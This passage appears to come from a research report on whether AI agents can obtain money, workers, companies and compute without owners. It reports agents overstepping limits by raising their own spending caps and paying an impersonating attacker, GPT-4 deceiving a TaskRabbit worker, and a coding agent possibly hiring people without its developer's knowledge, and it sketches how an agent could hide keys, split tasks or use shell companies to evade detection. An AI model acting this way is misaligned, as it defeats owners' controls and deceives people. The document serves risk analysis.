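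| Citigroup | 16 October | May not log in or make transactions | Share limited, read-only data through certain approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | Terms take effect on 24 November | Allowed at the customer's own risk | Use an agent until the bank limits or ends its access |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's position on an earnings call, where he named Muse and a rival called Instinct and warned about "rogue agents". The bank did not say when outside agents might be able to send money or pay bills. On 22 October, Gulf News reported that Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents as well, although a spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents in its systems.

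Wells Fargo changed its contract instead. Under the new terms, the bank treats every transaction an agent makes as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. It therefore no longer refuses agents at entry and keeps only the right to cut them off.

JPMorgan also changed its contract so that, from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. The bank presumably expects to miss some agents, since it would have little need for this clause if it expected to block them all.

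### Why the banks objected

One motive was to keep deposits that earn customers little interest. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move households' money out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest on average, into alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. Few people move their money every time they are paid, but an agent could do it every day.

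Banks lend out these deposits, so they would have to replace them with more expensive funding. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. If that cost is the extra interest on the replacement funding, the estimate implies that customers would move roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion out of their accounts.

JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The bank evidently objects only when outside software moves its customers' money, partly for security reasons and perhaps partly because an outside agent would have no reason to prefer JPMorgan's products.

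The security reasons are still good. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, with no stricter limits of its own. The bank keeps no separate record of what the agent did, and a criminal who tricked the agent could misuse those permissions. Banks also worry about agents that exceed a customer's instructions and about malicious programs that pose as legitimate agents. According to Gulf News, Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions beyond what customers asked for and that some had contacted customer service centres. But neither Axios nor Reuters reported a confirmed case of a customer losing money.

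These mixed motives complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that gatekeepers want to refuse an AI system that nobody answers for. The banks quickly refused agents, but most of those agents had an owner who could answer for them. A bank that fears losing deposits has more reason to block an obedient agent that looks for higher interest rates than to block an independent one that keeps its savings in a checking account.

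The refusal may also be temporary. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with services their customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review, but it has not yet decided whether banks may charge fees or who counts as a customer's representative. According to National Law Review, banks would have a financial reason to let agents in through an approved connection if the revised rule allowed reasonable fees. A bank could then set separate limits for each agent and revoke an agent's access without changing the customer's password.

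### Telling an agent from its owner

The banks announced their restrictions within weeks of Muse's rise, which is fast for large institutions. They had some practice, since JPMorgan had earlier fought with Plaid and similar companies over software that logged in with customers' passwords. Some of the blocks announced in October were also already in place. Gatekeepers can probably act this quickly when a new product resembles one they already know how to block, and when they would lose money by waiting.

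It is less clear how many agents banks catch. A source in the banking industry told Reuters that banks usually spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' passwords, but National Law Review says that a bank's systems cannot tell such an agent from the customer. Both may be partly right, because a password check cannot detect the difference, while software that monitors how someone uses a website sometimes can.

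Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that it blocks unauthorised agents' attempts to move money 10 to 20 times a week, but this figure doesn't show how many attempts it misses. Schwab would miss one or two a week if it caught nine attempts in ten, but 90 to 180 if it caught one in ten. Only an independent test could show which is closer to the truth.

Companies could make agents easier to detect by having them identify themselves. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help banks recognise agents whose makers cooperate. But an agent trying to pass as a person could leave the signal out, and so could a customer who knew the bank would block the agent if it sent the signal.

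All of this concerns access to accounts that real customers have already opened, which an independent agent would not have.

### How a wallet and x402 work

Cryptocurrency lets an agent do without a bank account because a wallet needs only a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program can generate by itself. One key is public and determines the wallet's address, while the other is secret. To make a payment, the agent writes a transfer instruction and signs it digitally with the secret key. Computers on the network can check the signature against the public key without learning the secret one, but they do not check who or what produced it.

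Marino and Juels note that one user can create many addresses. American regulation has largely adapted to this. Allen and colleagues explain that 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, treats people who spend their own virtual currency as "users". Only firms that exchange or administer the currency count as money transmitters and take on the duties of that status.

A wallet still needs a way to deal with sellers, and x402 is the most widely used system designed for agents. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response that the web's designers reserved for payments and that websites hardly ever used. A purchase goes as follows:

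1. The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a piece of data.
2. The website replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
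5. The agent asks again, and the website delivers.

The main commercial argument for this is that cards do not suit tiny payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents, and says card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle. On a 31-cent purchase, that fee would leave the seller about a tenth of a cent. Many services that agents use cost much less than 31 cents per request.

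Sellers can easily avoid a card fee on every request, however, by taking payment in advance. A customer can pay $20 by card, which costs the seller 88 cents in fees, and then make 20,000 requests at a tenth of a cent each. This works well for an agent that keeps using the same few services, but badly for one that buys a single item from each of a thousand. Allen and colleagues say the cryptocurrency industry has mostly shown only that its systems can work, and still has to show with numbers that they serve agents better than centralised ones.

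Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, began offering Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026 because, in its view, agents could recommend a trade or find a useful service but had to wait for a human to approve the payment. The wallets use x402 and let an agent spend, earn and trade by itself. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the user can limit the agent's spending per session and the size of each transaction. An agent with such a wallet has delegated access, like the agent that rented a server with its owner's card.

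Circle has a similar product. Circle's *Agent Wallets* explains that the system splits the wallet's key into two shares, hides both from the agent, and cannot move money without the user's involvement. An agent that uses this product holds cryptocurrency, but Circle still checks every transfer against sanctions controls before it reaches the blockchain.

### How much agents buy

Estimates of x402's size differ widely. *Hardening x402* (2026) repeats an estimate of $600 million a year as of early 2026, and Coinbase said in February that x402 had already handled more than 50 million transactions. The best independent count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers 280 days of payments up to 23 June 2026. It reports 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the main blockchain for x402. A rougher count on another blockchain, Solana, added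 49.5 million payments worth $9 million. Annualized, the two counts total about $69 million, less than an eighth of the $600 million estimate.

Part of the gap may arise because x402 payments are hard to identify. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers that a known facilitator had submitted. Without that condition, their count for Base would have risen by less than 3%, to 140.3 million transfers, but the total value would have risen from $44 million to $772 million. The difference comes from a few million larger transfers that probably have nothing to do with x402.

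Even the smaller total includes a lot of activity other than buying and selling. Suppose somebody puts money into a hundred wallets, has each pay another wallet, and then sends the money back to where it started. The blockchain records a hundred payments, although nobody has bought anything. This is cheap because facilitators pay the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

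The usual signs of fake trading don't help much here. Investigators of other markets look for accounts that trade at regular intervals, in identical amounts, with money from one source. A genuine agent might do all three, since it is software, it often pays fixed prices, and its owner may fund many agents from one account. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of linked wallets it came from.

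On that test, 21% of the payments on Base were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of wallets linked by common funding or unusually similar addresses. The study does not classify these payments as fake, because they may include the internal bookkeeping of legitimate companies, but it does not count them as evidence of independent customers. The remaining 15% went to somebody outside any group the researchers could identify.

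Fictitious payments made up 54% of the total by value. Genuine trade was therefore at most $20.3 million, and the researchers could trace only $188,000 to a service they could name. The true figure lies somewhere between those two. At Bottleneck Labs' running costs of about $135 a day, $188,000 over 280 days would keep five agents running, and $20.3 million would keep about 540 running.

The market also has few real sellers. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 things for sale on Base in June 2026, but payments for them would go to only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more in total. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites in the catalogue, about half still responded with a request for payment.

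These figures leave out agents that pay by card or through an ordinary account. They also don't show how many of the buyers were AI agents, because a person or a simple script can use x402 too. Still, they strongly suggest that agents don't yet have an economy of their own that runs on cryptocurrency. An agent that kept all its money in USDC and bought only through x402 would have a small selection of data and online services.

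### What worries critics about wallets

Marino and Juels worry more about what wallets make possible than about how much agents use them now. Besides the difficulty of stopping or reversing a payment, they point to two other properties of blockchains that ordinary money lacks. Addresses are pseudonymous, meaning they carry no names, and smart contracts, which pay out automatically, let strangers do business without having to trust each other.

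Their example is an agent that is told to increase its holdings of cryptocurrency and sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. People might discover the fraud but be unable to remove the contract. They might also be unable to find out which agent created it, or whether an agent created it. Even if someone found the agent and shut it down, the contract could keep taking money from new victims. The agent could also use another contract to offer a reward for work. Whoever did the work would know that payment was automatic, but not that the employer was software.

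This last possibility matters most for whether AI agents can gain power. Bottleneck Labs' agents found no customers partly because strangers had no reason to trust them. A smart contract could partly solve this problem when the agent is buying, since the seller can see that the money is there. It would help less when the agent is selling, because a contract can rarely verify the quality of work.

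Marino and Juels suggest that the ability to control cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, since cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. As part of its work on replication, METR has tested whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet. But a program can very easily generate the keys for a wallet, and an agent can't buy anything with an empty one. It would be more informative to test whether an agent can acquire cryptocurrency and find sellers who accept it.

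Some AI agents have had valuable wallets. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a social media account, received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and began to promote the coin. Its holdings came to be worth more than $1 million, but their value depended on people's interest in the joke, and Truth Terminal did not have to obtain the coins itself.

The study of x402 partly supports both sides on anonymity. Ling and colleagues could not tell from the blockchain who controlled a payment, and they never claim that any particular payment was genuine. This fits Marino and Juels' warning that observers may be unable to separate agents' activity from people's. But because the ledger is public, Ling and colleagues could trace where wallets got their money and group hundreds of thousands of them without asking a bank or a court. If an agent funds all its wallets from one source, anyone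 can trace them back to it.

Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet automates payment without making an agent independent, but CoinGeek's *Agentic AI & 'crypto'* quotes them as saying that blockchain payments can be useful where somebody might want to suppress a payment. An ordinary shopping agent seldom needs that protection, but an independent agent that every bank would turn away needs it badly. Wallets therefore probably benefit the agents people fear more than the ones they use.

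### Who can still stop a payment

Marino and Juels state that nobody can freeze a blockchain account. This is true of a currency such as Bitcoin but, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, not of the stablecoins that agents mostly use. The contract that runs a stablecoin can include a list of blocked addresses, and even someone with the secret key cannot move tokens out of a blocked address.

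However, issuers need more information to use that power than a bank would. A freeze applies to an address, so somebody has to connect the address to the agent and then look for its other wallets. The agent may have spent the money by then. Marino and Juels also point out that stablecoins are increasingly useful to money launderers even though issuers can freeze them, which suggests that issuers often act too late or not at all. There seems to be no public count of freezes involving AI agents.

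An agent needs an exchange to pay anyone who accepts only dollars in a bank account, as most landlords and employees presumably do. Exchanges vary by company and country in how strictly they check identities. Marino and Juels worry that agents and their suppliers will need exchanges less as more sellers accept stablecoins directly. If that happens, some control will pass from exchanges to the companies that issue stablecoins. There are fewer issuers than exchanges, and in the United States issuers must be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to.

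The facilitators of x402 are another possible point of control. Ling and colleagues identified 30 on Base, one of which handled most of the activity. A facilitator sees each payment before it reaches the blockchain and, according to *Hardening x402*, also receives an unencrypted description of what the agent is buying and why. The paper treats this as a threat to privacy, but the description would also let a facilitator refuse certain purchases. However, anyone can set up a facilitator, so an agent refused by one could look for another.

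Sellers can also refuse to deal with AI agents. Amazon has put technical blocks on Muse and sent legal demands to Perplexity over its browser agent, and Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents. These companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want human visitors. An agent with its own money would have as much trouble buying from them as one using its owner's credit card.

Finally, an agent has to run on some machine. If the machine's owner switches it off, the cryptocurrency stays at its address, and nobody can spend it unless a copy of the secret key exists elsewhere. Another copy of the agent could hold that key, so investigators who wanted to stop a well-prepared agent would have to freeze its money as well as shut down its server. Freezing the money alone would leave the agent running until its next bill came due.

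### Agents that raised their own spending limits

Most products that give agents money rely on a spending cap. CoinTurk reports on an autumn 2026 study in which researchers at Yale and Cornell Tech tested whether agents would respect one. They put 10 USDC in a Circle agent wallet and set a daily limit of one cent. They gave ten AI models access to the wallet, the internet and an email inbox, and ran each model 20 times in every scenario.

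In one scenario, which involved no attack on the system, the researchers asked the agent to pay some bills, but its one-cent spending limit was too low to cover them. Nine of the ten models raised their own limit at least once without human approval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It spent what the limit allowed and told the user which bills it had not paid.

The agents could do this because their tools gave them access to the method the owner was supposed to use to approve changes. Anthony Anzalone, one of the researchers, said that most agent payment systems confirm that an approval has arrived but cannot guarantee that a human gave it. A colleague, Samuel Breckenridge, said the weakness can appear wherever a code stands in for a person and an agent can get the code, not just with Circle or email.

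"At least once in 20 runs" covers a wide range of behaviour. A model that raised its limit 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.95^20), so some of the nine may do it only occasionally. Claude Opus 5.5 never raised its limit, which is clearly better than the others, but 20 runs are too few to show that it never would. A model that raised its limit 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing so in 20 runs.

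The agents had a fairly innocent reason. The owner had asked them to pay bills but had also set a limit that made this impossible, and nine models at least sometimes put the task ahead of the limit. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes similar reasoning by an OpenAI research model, which in June 2026 used someone else's worthless test coins without permission to finish an assignment. Neither case required the AI to want money or independence.

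In another scenario, a simulated attacker posed as the wallet's owner. The researchers had asked the agents only to summarise emails, yet five of the ten models raised the limit and sent the attacker money at least once. This is more worrying than an agent overpaying a bill, because the money goes to a criminal. The tests used real USDC but took place under controlled conditions, and the study reports no attacks on actual Circle customers.

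The researchers told Circle what they had found. Circle warns users in its setup documents to keep agents away from the inbox they use for approvals, but CoinTurk found no mention of a change to the product in the company's statements. The study suggests that wallets with similar approval systems, including those from Coinbase and MetaMask, could have the same weakness, though the researchers did not demonstrate it on those wallets.

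Circle has published a trial of its own with more favourable results. It gave several agents money to spend on live sports data and on predictions about three matches, and none exceeded its cap. The trial's designers had made it impossible for an agent to raise its own cap, whereas agents in the university study could access the approval process. The two results suggest that a cap works when the agent cannot change it, and that with most models an owner should not rely on the agent to respect it.

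To put approval out of software's reach, the researchers built Countersign, an open-source prototype for Android and Apple devices. A person physically confirms a particular transaction on a trusted device that the agent does not control. Because each confirmation applies to one transaction, an agent could not obtain approval for a small payment and use it for a large one.

This should work well for occasional large payments. If an agent makes thousands of payments a day, a person would need to confirm them in bulk or only above some amount. Marino and Juels propose asking for human approval only when a transaction looks unusual, and they want research on how agents might persuade people to approve payments without thinking. These controls wouldn't affect an independent agent that generated its own keys, because nobody would have capped its wallet or be there to confirm its payments.

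## Whether hired people and companies can act for an AI

An independent AI agent with money in its own wallet cannot show a passport, sign a paper lease or collect a registered parcel, but it may be able to pay someone who can. It could hire a person for an afternoon, or act through a company, which has the legal standing that software lacks. Either would help it deal with gatekeepers that would refuse it as a customer.

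People have already accepted jobs from software, but nobody has shown that any of the software had no owner. Companies with no people in them still exist mostly in legal theory.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case dates from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help it with a captcha. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had asked the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the captcha.

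A researcher operated the website for GPT-4 because the model could not browse the web, and a researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. People often retell the story as if GPT-4 had acted alone. OpenAI reported that this version of GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating by itself.

The test showed that a model would lie to a person it was hiring, and that one worker who suspected something went ahead anyway. It did not show that a model could find, pay and manage people. Agents have improved a lot since then, and the ones Bottleneck Labs tested in 2026 could browse, write emails and spend money without help. Workers' incentives have changed much less, because someone who suspects an odd customer can still earn a small fee by not asking again.

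### Hiring people through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for work that requires a physical body. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026 after building it with AI tools in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

People list their skills, location and hourly rate on the site. An agent uses a software interface to search the profiles and post a task, and the agent or its owner then chooses a worker. The site holds the payment in escrow until the hirer approves proof of the work, often a photo. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists several tasks that matter for gatekeeping, including collecting packages that require identification, attending meetings, and signing documents where digital signatures are not acceptable.

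At launch, workers received stablecoins, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer who had signed up as a worker reports that by July payments ran through cards and bank transfers, which depend on ordinary financial institutions. During registration, the site told him that its public tasks were not available in his country. It probably excluded him because its payment system exposed it to sanctions rules.

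The site has attracted far more workers than jobs. In its first days it claimed over 70,000 sign-ups, but Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. The site's counters later showed more than 160,000 people and 81 AI agents. RentAHuman claimed 776,000 people by July and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Nobody outside the company seems to have verified these totals.

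Two studies counted the jobs instead. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site reported having 539,000 workers. The listings had room for 12,049 people, because a single listing can seek hundreds of workers. Hirers had filled 295 of those places, or about 2.4%, although the paper gives the figure as 0.8% elsewhere. Half the listings had at least 29 applications. Of the 37 listings that hirers had marked as completed, 35 had no recorded hires.

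*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 tasks on 31 May, 404 of which hirers had already cancelled. All but one of the 779 tasks were on RentAHuman. The other was on a rival marketplace, and a second rival had none. Both studies may have missed private bookings. Some users have evidently paid, since in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* the founder claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The company also describes trials such as a laundromat managed by AI.

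Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, offered himself for hire to AI agents for two days in February and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent approached him, even when he cut his rate to $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours and then emailed him. He accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi, and the flyers were not ready when he arrived.

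Every task he tried turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. Other early jobs were more practical but no more successful. Landes describes a $40 request to collect a package from a San Francisco post office, which drew 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. An independent agent would need people to run this sort of errand. The site supplied applicants, but somebody or something still had to choose one and arrange the collection.

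### How many of the employers were software

Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of their 303 listings, about a third, to 28 accounts using channels built for software. They treat this figure as a minimum for automation because some automated listings may also have come through the ordinary website. As further evidence of automation, they report that 42% of listings in the software channels followed the previous one by less than a minute, compared with 17% on the website.

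But a person can write a short script that posts 20 listings in ten minutes, and a listing that a person had dictated to a chatbot would come through the same channels. So the study gives a reasonable estimate of how many listings software submitted, but a much poorer one of how many an AI system had thought of.

A few listings look more like an agent's own idea. An account called Cursor Agent, apparently a coding assistant, posted seven software and design tasks, and the researchers suggest that it may have done so without the developer's knowledge. If so, the agent exceeded its delegated access. Another account offered $90 to design a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The account's owner might have written that as a joke, and the listing doesn't show whether the owner or an agent wrote it.

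YeckehZaare used the site's labels and got a lower figure. On 31 May, 72 of the 779 tasks (about 9%) had a label naming an agent or a bot as the hirer. Those 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names. The labels are unreliable in both directions because hirers or platforms supply them. In February, 300 of 303 hirers were labeled as human, including every account that used the software channels.

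Neither study identified an agent that hired people without a person behind it. Somebody had to connect the agent to the site and fund its account, and in Rogers's case the work promoted a company that presumably knew about it. RentAHuman shows that people will take orders from software and that software can reach them cheaply, but the evidence so far covers only agents that people had given access. An independent agent could use the same interface, but it would first need money, and it would have to manage workers better than the agents Rogers encountered.

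### A company with nobody in it

Hiring a person gets one task done, but a company can hold money and contracts for years while its staff come and go. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a firm that replaced its workers with machines, let computers make its decisions and bought back all its own shares. According to the JURIST commentary, he thought nothing in corporate law prevented this and outsiders would hardly notice.

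Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, turned this into a legal argument in 2014. He used the limited-liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, or "members", are generally not responsible for its debts. Members can write most of an LLC's rules themselves in an operating agreement. In outline, Bayern's argument goes like this:

1. A person forms an LLC as its only member.
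2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The person leaves, and the agreement keeps the company in existence without members.

The software never becomes a legal person on this account. The company already is one, and the software controls what it does.

The third step is the most doubtful. Under the model LLC act that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default that an operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. As a fallback, he suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so each always has a member.

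The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading in 2018. An operating agreement is a bargain among members, and it is unclear whom it binds when none remain. State laws also differ. Delaware, where many companies register, generally dissolves an LLC with no members unless a new member joins in time. American courts can also disregard a company's separate legal existence when somebody uses it for fraud. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so a bank or supplier that knowingly dealt with one would take a legal risk.

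An agent may not need Bayern's argument to hold, however. If a human remains a member on paper and simply approves what the software proposes, the company is legally ordinary and nearly as useful to the agent. Wyoming even lets an algorithm manage some blockchain-based LLCs. But keeping a human member makes the agent less secure, because that person could dismiss the software at any time.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies, and this alarmed him. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. A company would also give software an identity that hid the fact that it was software. He doubted that any one government could prevent software from controlling companies, because companies can easily move to another jurisdiction and jurisdictions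 compete to register them.

His argument is strongest on concealment and weaker on how the software would come to control a company, since a human would have to give it control or sell the company to a buyer who never appeared in person. He also wrote before anyone had tried to make an AI agent run even a small shop. Trials since then suggest that poor judgement would ruin many companies run by AI before a regulator found them.

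### Ownership registers and personhood laws

LoPucki complained in particular that American governments did not know who controlled the companies they registered. Congress addressed this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. Beneficial owners are the people who own at least a quarter of a company or have substantial control over it.

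In March 2025, FinCEN removed most of this duty with an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. The rule left reporting duties only for certain foreign companies registered to do business there. Bayern's company would be exempt because it would be American, and its registration papers might name only the person who filed them.

Under a separate rule, American banks have had to identify the main owners of most companies that open accounts since 2018, along with one individual who has significant responsibility for running the company. A company with no people could not truthfully name anyone, so it would first have trouble when opening a bank account, not when registering, unless it used only cryptocurrency.

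Britain checks for human involvement earlier. Every British company must have at least one human director, and in November 2025 the government began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. These rules would stop a company that admitted to having no people, but not one with a paid stand-in. Researchers posing as customers have also found that many firms that set up companies fail to ask for proper identification.

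By the end of 2025, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had laws that deny legal personhood to AI or exclude it from the definition of a person. These laws rule out directly granting AI the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. They do much less to weaken Bayern's argument, in which the legal person is the company.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have prevented AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a law would make it riskier to put software formally in charge. But a human manager who always followed software's advice would probably comply with the law, and it is hard to write a rule against taking advice.

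### Who answers for what the software does

If the agent has an owner, American courts can usually hold somebody to the contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Courts generally treat the software as a tool of whoever uses it. The lawyer in JURIST asks whether the user is the developer, the account holder or the platform, and a worker owed $40 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to settle that question.

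Responsibility for harm is less settled, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes it as an open question. Criminal guilt generally depends on what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, and civil liability often depends on what they should have foreseen. An agent with a broad goal might give a worker an unlawful instruction that the agent's owner neither wrote nor expected. The owner may then not be guilty, and the worker may not be either if the task looked innocent.

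An independent AI agent has no owner to sue, so the intermediary may be the only person who can be sued. Under a widely accepted principle of American agency law, someone who signs for a principal, knowing that it does not exist or cannot make contracts, normally becomes a party to the contract. A person who knowingly signed a lease for an ownerless AI agent would therefore owe the rent. If a company took the lease instead, the company would owe the rent, and the landlord could pursue its assets.

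The worker also lacks an employer's protection. Financial Express found no mention of insurance on RentAHuman's website. HRD's *AI's latest side hustle*, which discusses Canadian workers, points out that the hirer might be an agent created by an anonymous developer, running in another country and paying in cryptocurrency. A worker injured on such a job could have a good legal claim but nobody to bring it against.

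All of this depends on what the worker knew, which is usually little. In February, the labels on RentAHuman hardly ever identified hirers as software, and the TaskRabbit worker asked directly and was lied to. Yet YeckehZaare found that 31% of tasks required workers to prove their own identity. Even an honest label would show only that the hirer was software, not whether it had an owner.

### What an intermediary adds and what it risks

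Every person an agent hires can refuse the job or tell somebody about it. Rogers never delivered the flowers, and he described the agent's messages in a national magazine. If each worker independently has a 2% chance of reporting the agent to someone who acts on it, an agent that hires one person will probably escape notice, but one that hires 50 has about a 64% chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.98^50).

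An agent could lower that risk by giving each worker a small, harmless-looking part of a larger job. The JURIST commentary warns that only the agent and whoever instructed it might then understand the whole job. Workers who see nothing odd in their own tasks have little to report. The marketplace is better able to spot the pattern because it has all of a customer's listings in one database. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and they judged only one of those 52 harmless. They found no sign that the site used even basic screening of this kind.

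Splitting up the work does not suit every purpose. Someone who signs for a warehouse, opens its bank account and answers the tax office's letters will learn a lot about the business. That person also has reason to fear prosecutors, who can charge a human helper even when they cannot reach the hirer. Americans who helped North Korean remote workers pass as US residents have gone to prison.

The intermediary can also steal. Suppose an agent pays someone $2,000 a month to hold $200,000 of property in their own name. That person could gain 100 months' fees by keeping the property, and the agent cannot go to court to recover it. Escrow protects the agent when it buys a $10 photo, but not when it needs a trustworthy owner for a building. The agent could split the property among 20 people, with $10,000 each, so that each would gain only five months' fees by stealing. But its monthly bill would rise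 from $2,000 to $40,000, and 20 people would know something about the agent.

A company partly solves this problem, since it can own the property and sue an employee who takes it. But in American courts a company generally has to appear through a lawyer. The agent would need to find one and explain who was giving the instructions, and it would be in trouble if the other side asked to question the person in charge.

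## Whether AI agents can obtain computing hardware

An AI agent always needs compute, though it can do without a lawyer or a company, at least for a while. It acts only while a processor is running it, so whoever owns that processor can stop it.

Small amounts of compute are fairly easy to get. In tests, AI models have handled most of the steps in renting a server but failed the identity check, which American law does not yet require cloud companies to carry out. Large amounts are harder to get quietly, because few companies sell the best chips and governments have begun to track where the chips go.

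### Accounts, rented processors and bought ones

An agent has two parts. One is a language model, which needs specialised processors to run at a useful speed. The other is a much smaller program, often called a harness, that gives the model its instructions, keeps its notes and carries out its commands. The two parts can run on different machines. Many agents run only the harness on their own server and send each request to the company that hosts the model through a paid interface called an API.

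| Route | What the agent needs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a model through an API | An account, a way to pay, and a cheap server for the harness | The company that runs the model, or the server's host |
| Rent specialised processors | A cloud account, more money, and a copy of a model's weights | The cloud provider |
| Buy processors | A supplier, a building, electricity, and a person to install them | Whoever controls the building or its power supply |

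An agent with an API account can use the strongest models on sale, but it depends on a company that can examine its requests and close the account. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment worked this way and cost about $135 a day each. If the company cut off such an agent, the harness could in principle switch to another developer's model and keep the agent's notes and wallet keys. It would need to open a new account first, and only a few companies offer the strongest models.

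An agent that has a copy of its own weights doesn't need an account with a developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so the agent would have to steal them or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

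The gap may be wider for long tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, cites a gap of four months on a general capability index but eight months on METR's time horizon. Even so, gatekeepers who rely on developers to cut off a dangerous agent may have less than a year before an open model can do the same things.

Buying hardware protects an agent from cloud providers but makes it depend on people. Somebody has to take delivery of the processors, plug them in and pay the electricity bill, and that person could keep the processors. Buying makes most sense for an agent that already has money and trusted helpers, as in Karnofsky's idea of a headquarters. A new agent would more likely rent.

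### What AISI's replication tests found

The most detailed test of whether models can obtain and use compute is *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI. It was published in April 2025, so its scores are best treated as a baseline. *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's storage, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it on those machines for a long time. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

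The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when it faced only the hardest version of each. These are "pass@10" scores, meaning the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous way to score. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and the result exceeds 50% once p is above about 6.7%. A model that failed 14 times out of 15 could therefore just about reach the mark. That is reasonable for renting a server, since an agent that one company turns away can try another. It is too generous for a task where one failure alerts somebody.

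The models did well at using clearly laid-out websites and services. They could navigate a cloud provider's site, choose a suitably sized server, start it and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They could also get past simple security to copy model weights, but struggled with more realistic defences. They had trouble setting up copies that would keep running, and they failed completely at a simulated identity check.

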